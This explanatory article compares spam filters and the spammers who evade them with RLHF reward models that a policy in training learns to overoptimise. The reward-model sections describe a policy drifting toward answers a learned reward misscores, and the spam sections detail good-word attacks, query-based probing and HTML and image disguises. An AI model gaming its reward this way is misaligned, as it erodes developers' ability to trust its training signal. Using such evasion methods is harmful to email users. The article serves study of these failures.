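# How adversaries adapt to learned reward functions: the record of spam filtering and retraining

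## What is a learned scoring function, and who tries to game it?

A learned scoring function is software that takes an input, such as an email or a chatbot's answer, and gives it a number. People label examples, and an algorithm adjusts the function until its numbers fit the labels well, without anyone writing out its rules. The number then determines, for example, whether a mail server blocks a message, how high a search engine ranks a page, or how much a training program rewards an AI system for its answer.

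Once something valuable depends on a score, getting an undeserved good score becomes worthwhile. A spammer profits when a filter gives an advertisement the same score as a letter from a friend. The algorithm that trains an AI system keeps changes that raise the score, even if they don't improve the answers. Researchers call the party gaming the function the adversary, though it need not be malicious or have a mind. An adversary is any person or process that gains when the function scores an input wrongly and changes its inputs to cause such errors.

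### How a filter learns from labelled mail

In the 1990s people fought junk mail with hand-written rules, which needed constant repair as the junk changed. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues proposed learning the filter from examples instead, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They used 1,789 real messages, 1,578 of them junk. They trained the filter on the earlier messages and tested it on the last 251 to arrive. Using words alone, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it blocked was junk. When they added about 35 hand-picked phrases (such as "be over 21") and about 20 other clues, like the hour of sending, those figures rose to 98.3% and 100%.

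Their method, naive Bayes, is mostly counting. For each word, the program works out how often it turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

log-odds of a word = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that appears in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a value of ln 10, or about +2.3. A word equally common in both gets zero, and one more common in legitimate mail gets a negative value. The filter scores a message by adding up the values of its words, plus a constant for how common spam is overall. If the total is above a threshold, the filter blocks the message.

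The "naive" part is the assumption that words occur independently of each other once you know whether the message is spam. That is false, since words like "free" and "money" tend to appear together, but the method works surprisingly well.

*A Plan for Spam* (Paul Graham, 2002) gives the word probabilities for a message from Graham's own email. His filter had learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it scored each new message using only the fifteen words that best indicated whether it was spam. In this message, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of 0.99, which adds 4.6 to the score in log-odds. "Shortest" and "mandatory" each subtracted 3.0. In total, seven words added 21.5 and eight subtracted 19.3, leaving a score of 2.23. The filter blocked any message with a spam probability above 0.9, or 2.20 in log-odds, so it caught this one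 by a margin of 0.03.

### The threshold and its two errors

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate message and a false negative when it lets spam through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Hardly anyone thinks the two are equally bad, since deleting a stray advertisement takes a second, while a lost job offer may never be noticed. Graham compared a filter with false positives to an acne cure that might kill the patient. He also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, because users stop checking what the filter has caught.

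Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, turned this into a rule. Suppose that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as costly as letting a spam message pass. The filter should then block a message only if

P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) > λ

The right λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. They tested three ways of handling it on 2,412 messages from a linguists' mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the best result they found for each.

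| What happens to a blocked message | λ | Spam probability needed to block | Spam caught | Blocked mail that was spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender gets a request to resend it, and nobody counts the sender's trouble | 1 | 0.5 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| The sender gets the same request, and the trouble counts | 9 | 0.9 | 78.4% | 99.5% |
| The provider deletes it | 999 | 0.999 | 63.7% | 100% |

Androutsopoulos and colleagues did not trust the result in the last row, though it looks respectable. At λ = 999, one false positive counts for more than missing all 481 spam messages, so a single one makes the filter worse than no filter. The filter avoided false positives at only one of the vocabulary sizes they tried. They concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough for a provider that deletes what it blocks.

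Email providers deliberately set the spam threshold high to avoid blocking legitimate mail. A spammer's message can therefore look somewhat suspicious and still reach the inbox, as long as its score stays below the threshold.

### A reward model is the same kind of thing

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm then makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The rule the system uses to choose what to do is called its policy. A chatbot's policy is the probability it gives each possible response to a prompt.

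An Atari game has a built-in reward, its score, but most useful tasks do not. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and proposed learning the reward from people's feedback. Their approach assumes that people can often judge a result more easily than they could produce it, though they acknowledged that this does not hold for every task.

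*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that the idea could work. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the policy. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, a movement whose reward is hard to write by hand. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, but the human judges saw less than 1% of it. The learned function scored the rest, much as a spam filter sorts messages for a user who has no time to read them all.

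Developers train chatbots in a similar way, with written answers in place of clips. People compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model, R, gives each answer a number, and the fitting procedure assumes that the numbers relate to people's choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers A is one half if the two rewards are equal, about 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' ratings. Fitting R means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

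The link to spam is closer than it may look. Rearranging the formula gives

ln [ P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) ] = R(A) − R(B)

so a gap in reward is a log-odds, just as a spam score is. One measures how strongly the evidence favours "spam" over "legitimate", the other how strongly a judge is likely to favour A over B.

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives Bradley–Terry as the basis of the most common way to train a reward model. It warns that preference labels are judgements, which people make under time pressure and sometimes disagree about, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. If enough labellers do this, R will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

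The formula has weaknesses too. It assumes that preferences depend only on the difference in reward, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will generally prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences break both assumptions. Like the independence assumption in naive Bayes, the assumptions are false but convenient, and often good enough on data like the training data.

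A subtler problem is that comparisons fix only the order of the answers, so R can rank every pair correctly and still be far from the true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a case where answers fall into separate clusters. The model may learn accurate rankings inside each cluster, but the data contain very little information about how one cluster compares with another. That hardly matters until something pushes the answers towards wherever R is highest.

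Policy training does exactly that. The policy writes answers, R scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well, over thousands of steps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard version, which includes a brake. From each reward the algorithm subtracts a penalty,

β × ln [ probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start ]

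so that an answer the original policy would almost never have given has to score higher to be worth giving. The brake slows the movement without stopping it. As training goes on, the policy produces answers unlike any that the judges compared, and R has to score them regardless. Researchers use the word overoptimisation for training that continues past the point where a higher score still means a better answer.

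### Why this differs from ordinary change

Both cases begin with a function that fits past data, and in both an optimiser then changes the data. The original fit may have been sound. "Madam" really was a sign of spam in Graham's mail in 2002. But using the function gives someone a reason, or a training algorithm a direction, to break the old pattern.

Concept drift is the general term in machine learning for data that change over time. Most drift has nothing to do with the model. For example, the products that spam advertises would change from year to year even if no filter existed. Retraining on recent mail is a sensible response to that sort of change. Adversarial drift is the part of concept drift that the deployed function causes.

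*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. It notes that learning methods built for concept drift allow the data to change, but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. The distinction matters because such methods can adjust to a shift that has happened, but do not account for the new shift that their next update will provoke.

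*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three marks of adversarial drift: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on which classifier is in use, and it is aimed at making that classifier fail. An adversary may therefore learn to evade the alarm meant to detect drift. But the classifier's designer also has some influence over which changes come next, because adversaries would have used different tricks against a different filter.

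A reward model fits the second mark very well and the others less well. Spammers can't rewrite legitimate mail, so it stays roughly the same, whereas a policy in training writes every answer that the reward model scores. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score, even where the score is wrong, but it isn't designed to make the reward model fail.

### Is retraining enough?

The usual remedy in both fields is to collect the adversary's latest inputs, label them and fit the function again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this cycle mathematically. Its premise is that a prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, deploying a model with settings θ produces data D(θ). Retraining means finding the best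 model for D(θ), deploying it, and repeating the process on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that the cycle of adaptation and retraining, which people tend to regard as a game of cat and mouse, can settle at a model that is already the best fit to the data it causes, so further retraining changes nothing. They proved that retraining reaches such a model if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss (the measure of error) is smooth and strongly convex, shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

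The proof does not cover reward models, because they are neural networks, whose loss is generally not a bowl in this sense. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data twice, which is false if spammers have learned a new trick in the meantime. Even when retraining does settle on a stable point, *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) points out that this point can be drastically worse than the best one available.

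Practitioners have disagreed from early on about how well learned filters would hold up. Graham thought that most antispam techniques had worked like pesticides, breeding resistant bugs, but he had more hope for filters that learn, because when spammers misspell a word to hide it, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word was. Two years later Dalvi and colleagues saw an endless game in which people had to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. The same uncertainty surrounds reward models. Wolf and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether repeated retraining cures overoptimisation, only postpones it, or starts a cycle in which it keeps returning in new forms. If an adversary will always find a way to game a learned scoring function in time, is regular retraining enough to keep the function useful?

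## How does a spammer get past a trained filter?

Suppose a filter blocks a spammer's advertisement and is not retrained. The spammer wants to change the advertisement just enough to get it delivered. Padding it with irrelevant words or removing the product's name makes it sell less, so the spammer looks for the change that gets past the filter and loses the fewest sales. Researchers call this evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained function passes it, while keeping what makes it worth sending.

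### The cheapest change that works

Dalvi and colleagues wrote this down as an optimisation problem. The gap is the distance between a message's score and the threshold. Each possible change has a cost and lowers the score by some amount, which they measured in log-odds. The spammer's problem is then to

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total drop in log-odds ≥ gap

A spammer disguises a message to get past the filter only if the changes cost less in total than the delivered message earns.

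In an invented example, a message has a log-odds score of 6.5, and the filter's owner gains 1 for every correct decision, loses 1 for every spam message delivered, and loses 10 for every legitimate message blocked. Blocking a legitimate message is then 11 worse than delivering it, and delivering a spam message is 2 worse than blocking it, so the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 11/2, or 5.5. In log-odds that threshold is ln 5.5 = 1.70, so the message scores 4.8 above it.

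The spammer knows three words that are typical of legitimate mail, and adding them lowers the message's score by 1.8, 1.7 and 1.4. The message gets through only with all three, which together lower the score by 4.9.

Now suppose the owner worries more about losing good mail and sets the penalty for a false positive at 1,000. The threshold rises to ln 500.5 = 6.22, the gap shrinks to 0.28, and any one of the three words is enough to get the message through. With a penalty of 100, the spammer would need two. Evasion becomes easier because of the higher penalty, since the message and the word values are the same.

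If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer adds the strongest good words until the message passes the filter. If penalties differ, for example because longer words carry larger ones, the spammer faces a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the best set of items within a limit. No known fast method solves every such problem exactly, but this gives the filter little protection because a good approximate answer can be computed quickly. Dalvi and colleagues did this by rounding the log-odds to whole steps. Their program needed about half a second per message when the penalty depended on word length, and less than five milliseconds when it was the same for all words.

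Attacks on other learned classifiers have the same mathematical form. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, describe them as a search for a small change that makes the classifier give the wrong label. They stress that the altered input must still work as intended. Researchers who attack image classifiers can mostly ignore this constraint, because recolouring a few pixels doesn't ruin a picture. But if a malware author replaces an instruction to write a file with one to read a file, the program may stop working. The constraint is easier to meet with spam, since a spammer can add a paragraph of small talk below an advertisement without changing the advertisement itself.

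### A filter built for one exact attack

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, the collection of linguists' mail and 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. A delivered spam message earned the spammer 20 units and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The filter was naive Bayes, with the penalty for a false positive set at 10. It missed 94 spam messages without an attack and all 481 once the spammer could add words.

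They then built a second classifier on the assumption that spammers attack in exactly this way. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. A message now looks suspicious if it scores just below the old threshold but would score above it without a few words that strongly indicate legitimate mail.

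| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the standard filter | Spam missed by the filter built for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words, at one unit each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, at one unit each | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added words to their spam, the new classifier missed 93 messages and had no false positives. Without an attack, the standard filter had missed 94 and had two false positives. With a false-positive penalty of 1,000, the standard filter missed 165 messages without an attack and 481 with one, while the new classifier missed 164 under attack.

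The calculation needs information that a real defender lacks. The designer has to know which changes the spammer can make, what each one costs and how much a delivered message earns. It also assumes that the spammer always chooses the cheapest disguise and believes the old filter is still in use, and that the original training mail is free of poisoning, meaning examples planted to spoil the training. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that in practice each side could only roughly guess the other's costs, and left imprecise knowledge for later work.

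The lack of false positives depends heavily on these assumptions. If every spammer who would benefit from a disguise uses one, then a message that looks like undisguised spam can't be spam, and the new classifier should deliver it. This lets through a few legitimate messages that resemble spam. But if the designer applies the formula literally, a spammer who changes nothing can also get through with a message that the original filter would have blocked.

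Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) argued in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* that the problem is trivial if a designer knows exactly how spammers alter their messages, because the designer can recover the originals and filter those. They considered such knowledge impossible in reality. Even with all the information it needed, the new classifier in the synonym test missed 164 messages.

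### Finding the good words

The standard filter's 481 misses also depend on a generous assumption, this time in the spammer's favour. Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer the filter's exact weights, the amounts each word adds to or subtracts from the score, which real spammers have to work out for themselves.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could learn just by sending test messages, called queries, to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones arrive. They studied linear filters, which, like naive Bayes, score a message by adding up the weights of its features (mostly its words).

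The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter delivers it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. The spammer can then test any word by adding it to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the result gets through, the word makes a message look less like spam to the filter.

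Lowd and Meek proved that if such a filter's features can vary continuously, a spammer can measure every weight as precisely as necessary, using a number of queries that grows only moderately with the number of features. A near-optimal evasion then changes only one feature, the one that lowers the score most relative to what the spammer loses by changing it.

Words are harder to work with than continuous features, because a word is either in a message or not. Even finding out whether a given word could ever change the filter's verdict can be computationally intractable. The spammer can manage without knowing this by starting from a message the filter delivers and treating each difference from the advertisement as a change. The spammer undoes every change that isn't needed for delivery, and replaces two changes with one wherever the filter still delivers the result. When no such step remains,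 the message has at most twice as many changes as the smallest disguise that would work. If a disguise less than half as large existed, one of its changes would do more to get the message delivered than some two of the current changes combined, so the spammer could still replace those two with it.

They tested the method on two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (maxent), trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maxent chooses the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible, instead of setting each one from that word's counts alone. The spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent. With a list of only 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000. More than half of the disguised messages changed at most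 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50%.

The method could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maxent. In these runs, the search never found the borderline pair of messages because features that the spammer wasn't allowed to change decided the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably avoid this problem by altering the subject line or starting from other messages.

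Later theory suggested that more complicated filters can also be vulnerable to queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to a wider family of classifiers, including some that flag anything outside a sphere around normal data. It also showed that the attacker doesn't need to work out the classifier's whole boundary to find nearly the smallest change that gets a message through.

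### How many words does it take?

In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message to lower its spam score. Tens of thousands of queries is a lot for delivering one message, but the spammer can reuse good words in other messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to estimate how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter.

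In the first tests, the spammer got no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them that they had become a mild sign of spam. Adding common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best method was to add words that were much more frequent in ordinary text than in spam, which took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent.

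Those two numbers make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be, because each comes from the best of four text collections. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maxent, where the spammer would have needed 735 words. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use. Still, with a list drawn from Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, the spammer would have needed 257 words against one filter and 149 against the other, so even an unlucky choice could work.

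Feedback made the attack far more efficient:

| How the spammer picks words | Queries: naive Bayes | Words: naive Bayes | Queries: maxent | Words: maxent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares ordinary text with spam | 0 | 112 | 0 | 149 |
| Tests words and keeps the first good ones | 3,083 | 59 | 4,262 | 20 |
| Tests words and keeps the strongest | 61,982 | 29 | 68,987 | 9 |

In another experiment, Lowd and Meek added random words from lists of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it got through, stopping after 100 words. With the lists of the strongest words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maxent filter blocked 99.9% less.

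Whether test messages are worth sending depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million advertisements delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Spam earns very little per message. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a spammer selling a $50 product could make $25,000 if only 0.001% of recipients responded, which averages a twentieth of a cent per message. That is too little to pay for rewriting messages by hand, but a program can add the same word list to millions of them.

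The obvious countermeasures don't help much. If a filter looks for lists of unrelated words, the spammer can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain them. The owner could make the filter occasionally give the wrong verdict to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer can repeat each test and average the results, and ordinary users would have to deal with the extra mistakes.

Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a figure inflated by users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried a stricter limit of 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to good words, much as we would expect from the worked example.

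Attacks are easier if the spammer can see the filter's scores and not just its verdicts. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an attack on six neural-network filters that submits each word as a separate message and records its spam score. One query per word gives the attacker a dictionary of word scores to use on any message. The method is limited because these scores leave out context, which neural networks can take into account. Email users normally see only where a message ended up, so a spammer would have less information to work with.

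### Why high accuracy gives no protection

In the Hotmail experiments, the more accurate filter was easier to fool once the spammer could send queries. With both filters set to the same false-positive rate, maxent missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but the spammer needed only 9 well-chosen words to get past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

The maxent filter was easier to beat than naive Bayes because it put more weight on its strongest good features. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that adding features worth a total of −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the filter. The strongest good feature was worth −0.63 in maxent and only −0.13 in naive Bayes. Large weights helped maxent sort ordinary mail, but they also let a spammer lower a message's spam score more with each added word. When Lowd and Meek trained a maxent filter with smaller weights, their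 attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

Jorgensen and colleagues describe a larger 2005 study by Webb and colleagues that found a similar weakness in four kinds of filter. Each filter reached an accuracy as high as 98% on normal mail, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 75% when the researchers mixed pieces of legitimate messages into the spam.

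Accuracy figures usually come from test messages that resemble the training messages. If a filter classifies 98% of those correctly, that is very weak evidence of how well it will handle a message that someone writes after studying the filter.

A trained filter is vulnerable partly because it learns what accompanied spam in its training data. A message is spam because its recipients didn't want it, and no single word determines that. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained filters based on GPT-2 and BERT, two early and by now small language models, on Ling-Spam, and both reached about 99% accuracy. They then found 23 good words, including "linguist", "phonetic", "grammar", "workshop" and "arizona", by attacking a simpler filter of another type, so they needed no queries to the language models. When they put all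 23 at the start of each message, both filters missed every spam message.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds because the filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so the words added at the start probably pushed most of the advertisement past that limit. Placed at the end, the same words raised the share of missed spam only from 3.3% to 10.2% for GPT-2 and from 1.9% to 4.1% for BERT. But the limit makes this comparison less reliable too, because in longer messages the filters would not have read the added words.

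The list of good words is better evidence than the miss rates that some of the filters' apparent skill at recognising spam was familiarity with one mailing list. Mentioning Arizona doesn't make a message legitimate, but the word was common in some linguists' mail. For filters trained on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, the good words included "kaminski" and "enrononline". Tang and Li also ran the filters trained on linguists' mail on the Enron messages, without any attack, and accuracy dropped to 78% for GPT-2 and 70% for BERT.

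Training also places almost no limits on the scores of messages unlike any in the data. Twenty words, each present or absent, can form just over a million combinations, about twice the number of messages in the Hotmail training set. That filter had nearly 290,000 features, and it still has to score every possible combination. If nobody has yet sent a pill advertisement padded with a discussion of grammar, the training mail can't show how many words about grammar should offset the words about pills. A linear filter adds up the weights, so enough good words bring the total below the threshold.

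Spammers can exploit the same lack of data by misspelling words. A reader can often still recognise a word with two letters swapped, but a filter has no evidence about a spelling that was absent from its training data. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which small changes to the characters of a few important words cut the accuracy of neural-network filters on Enron spam from 99% to 40%.

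Jorgensen and colleagues designed a filter to stop good words from cancelling out bad ones. It divides an email into parts and blocks the whole message if any part looks like spam, so a harmless paragraph can't make up for an advertisement elsewhere. In their experiments, it held up better against added good words than standard filters did. They warned that spammers could get round the simplest version, which cuts each email in half, because it depends on where the words are. A spammer could, for instance, spread the good words through both halves.

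## How quickly did spammers adapt in practice?

Hotmail's first learned filter worked for months without retraining. Microsoft had trained it on mail that 20 users collected and labelled by hand, and words like "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam long afterwards. Learned filters were not yet common, so spammers had little reason to reword their messages to evade them.

As more mail services installed filters, spammers learned which obvious words to avoid and which harmless ones to add, so Microsoft had to gather more mail and retrain more often. By 2007 Microsoft was asking more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and it could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

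### From months to minutes

Hotmail's engineers found that spammers adapted within a week of deployment to some techniques that had worked well on a broad range of old mail. The engineers could not have predicted this from tests on old mail, because its senders had been trying to get past earlier filters. They gave no figures for how much of the benefit disappeared.

Spammers could adapt this fast partly because anyone could open a Hotmail account. A spammer could send test messages to their own account until one got through, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments. They could then keep checking the account during the mass mailing and change the text if messages stopped arriving.

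Some tricks were much easier to stop than others. Two used HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to hide a word like "free" from the filter. A spammer could replace one letter with its numeric code, or split the word with a comment that the mail program didn't display. The reader saw "free" either way, but fully interpreting the HTML of every message took more computing power than a mail server had available.

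In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised words by writing ordinary letters as numeric codes. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the codes were a reliable sign of spam. Spammers stopped using them soon after Hotmail and other services began to look for them, and by 2004 the share was 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam with split words rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word with HTML, some of them hard to detect, so when a filter caught one, spammers could use another.

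Spammers could make some changes without knowing anything about the filter's weights. By 2006, filter makers were blocking messages that contained links to known spam sites. Samosseiko and Thomas (2006) described how spammers responded by using new domains. Someone registered one, fyefga.org, at 1:28 on the morning of 16 February 2006. Two minutes later it appeared in spam traps, which are email addresses that exist only to catch spam, too soon for any list of known spam sites to have included it.

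Other changes took longer. Sharma, Myers and Lewis, engineers at the email security company Proofpoint, wrote in *Continual feature selection* that a feature might be very important to a filter at one point and irrelevant a few months later.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own filters. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) instead used an open-source filter, SpamAssassin, and a public collection of spam. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and 2010. This let them see how old filters handled spam from years later and how new filters handled spam from years earlier.

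SpamAssassin gives a message points for each rule it matches, and normally treats it as spam if the total passes 5. One rule checks for four misspellings of "Viagra". Guerra and colleagues used only the rules about the message itself, and switched off checks against blacklists and other outside information because they couldn't always recover what those lists had contained years earlier. People wrote the rules by hand, so the experiment is better evidence of how spammers react to filters in general than of how they react to learned filters.

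Developers changed the rules heavily between releases. The 2003 release dropped more than half of the 655 rules from 2002 and added 283 new ones. Guerra and colleagues measured how many of each release's new rules an average message matched. The number peaked around the year of release and then fell for every release except the 2009 one, because there was very little later mail to test it on. The rules from 2002 lost their effect more slowly than the others.

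They also worked out which release matched the most rules for each message. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out, which its developers had been able to study. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

That fall is relative, because "best" only compares the releases with each other. The 2007 release might still have blocked a message that matched more rules in the 2009 release. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases would have blocked them. The group sizes and detection rates imply that the 2007 release would have blocked about 80% of the whole collection, compared with about 30% for the 2002 release.

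Some of the decline would have happened even if spammers had ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to become less common whatever the filter does.

The collection changed too. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), a study of the same archive, reports that one of the archive's traps accepted mail for any name at its address and received a large amount of spam in 2006, most of it duplicates. The archive's owner then disabled the trap. Losing it may explain part of the difference between 2006 and 2007, but it can't explain why the other releases show the same pattern in other years.

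Many spammers barely adapted. In 2010, around a fifth of the spam was still of a kind that all six releases tended to recognise, probably with undisguised words like "Viagra" and "pill". Almost half belonged to a later kind that the 2007 and 2009 releases both caught about 99% of the time. Guerra and colleagues suggested that some spammers used outdated mailing software or still believed in their old methods.

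They also saw a 2010 increase in the share of spam that the 2007 release recognised best. They suspected that spammers were going back to tricks from 2006 because the newest release was worse at detecting those tricks.

The mix of fast and slow spammers makes averages misleading. A filter can catch most spam and still do badly against the few spammers who test their messages before sending them. Spam traps can't show how many of those messages reached an inbox, because they record spam whether or not a filter elsewhere would have stopped it.

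### Tricks that die out and tricks that stay

*Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) describes two main patterns. In extinction, a trick's share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero. In coexistence, spammers keep using a trick even though filters detect it. The two HTML tricks at Hotmail are an example of each, although the one that fits coexistence was still growing in 2004, so it's too early to say that it lasted.

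Guerra and colleagues looked for the same patterns by comparing how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. Most became less common, but others became more common. The table gives examples of both.

| What the rule looks for | Year of the release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| An invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
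| A subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| A sending computer with a name made of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Five of the ten persistent signs of spam that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving server. These signs probably lasted because spammers sent much of their mail from infected home computers, which often have names made from their network addresses. Such a name is harder to change than the wording or capitalization of a message.

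It is hard to prove that a filter made spammers abandon a particular trick. Pu and Webb thought that detection caused the slow decline of HTML disguises after the end of 2003. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against these disguises first appeared in its June 2004 release, and took this as support for that explanation. But the decline had been under way for about six months by then, so those rules could not have started it, though other filters might have.

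Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* repeated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. It classified 51% of SpamAssassin's tests as extinct, close to the original 48%, and 31% as coexisting, compared with 13% in the original. The remaining tests in both studies were too variable to fit either pattern.

The agreement on extinction is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published the exact criteria they used to sort the tests, so Irwin and Friedman had to create their own. Their criteria could count a trick as extinct if it never appeared in the mail they studied, even though spammers may never have used it. They also had fewer than 3,400 messages a month, compared with nearly 39,000 in the original study, and acknowledged that these differences severely limited the comparison.

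### Image spam, move by move

Spammers evaded text-based filters by putting the advertisement in an image and surrounding it with random, harmless text. Software that recognises text in images was too slow to run on mail servers, and probably not accurate enough when someone was trying to fool it.

At first, spammers mostly stored the image on the web and linked to it in the message. This saved them bandwidth, since most recipients never opened the message and so never downloaded the image. Many email providers responded by blocking most web images, but still showed images that came inside the message.

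Spammers then put the pictures inside their messages. They sent identical copies to millions of people, so filter makers began comparing incoming images with known spam images. Spammers responded by changing each copy slightly at random. Some cut the picture into pieces that came together only when the recipient's mail program displayed the message. By 2007 these messages were especially hard for software to identify.

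Each defence worked against the version of the trick then in use, and each time spammers kept the picture and changed how they delivered it. A new version needed both text that looked harmless to a learned filter and an image that differed from copy to copy to get past the matching system.

Sources differ on how common image spam became. Kaspersky, a security company, named graphics as a distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. But Wang and colleagues found that image attachments never appeared in more than 5% of the messages in their archive. That figure would exclude linked images, and the spam that reached their traps may have differed from what other people received. Wang and colleagues suggested that image spam may have stayed rare because services like Gmail hid images until the user chose to see them.

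### Does spam really change so fast?

In April 2004, Montanaro (2004) warned other developers of the SpamBayes filter against testing it on old messages, because spammers kept changing their methods and what had worked a month or even a week earlier might not work as well now. Juntunen (2004) replied on their mailing list, "You might be surprised." He had kept all the spam he'd received since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, and run SpamAssassin on it. Terry Sullivan had analysed the results and concluded that spam changed much more slowly than most people thought.

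Guerra and colleagues describe an analysis of 2,500 messages by Sullivan, who called the volatility of spam a myth. He used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few combined ones. Two combined measures kept 86% of the information about which rules the messages matched. The one that held 70% stayed the same over time, and the one that held 16% changed.

His numbers don't quite support that. SpamAssassin only records tricks it has rules for, so the data omit any new trick that lacks a rule. Spam can also change little on average and still beat a filter, because a spammer may need only a few extra words to get a message delivered, as Lowd and Meek's attacks showed.

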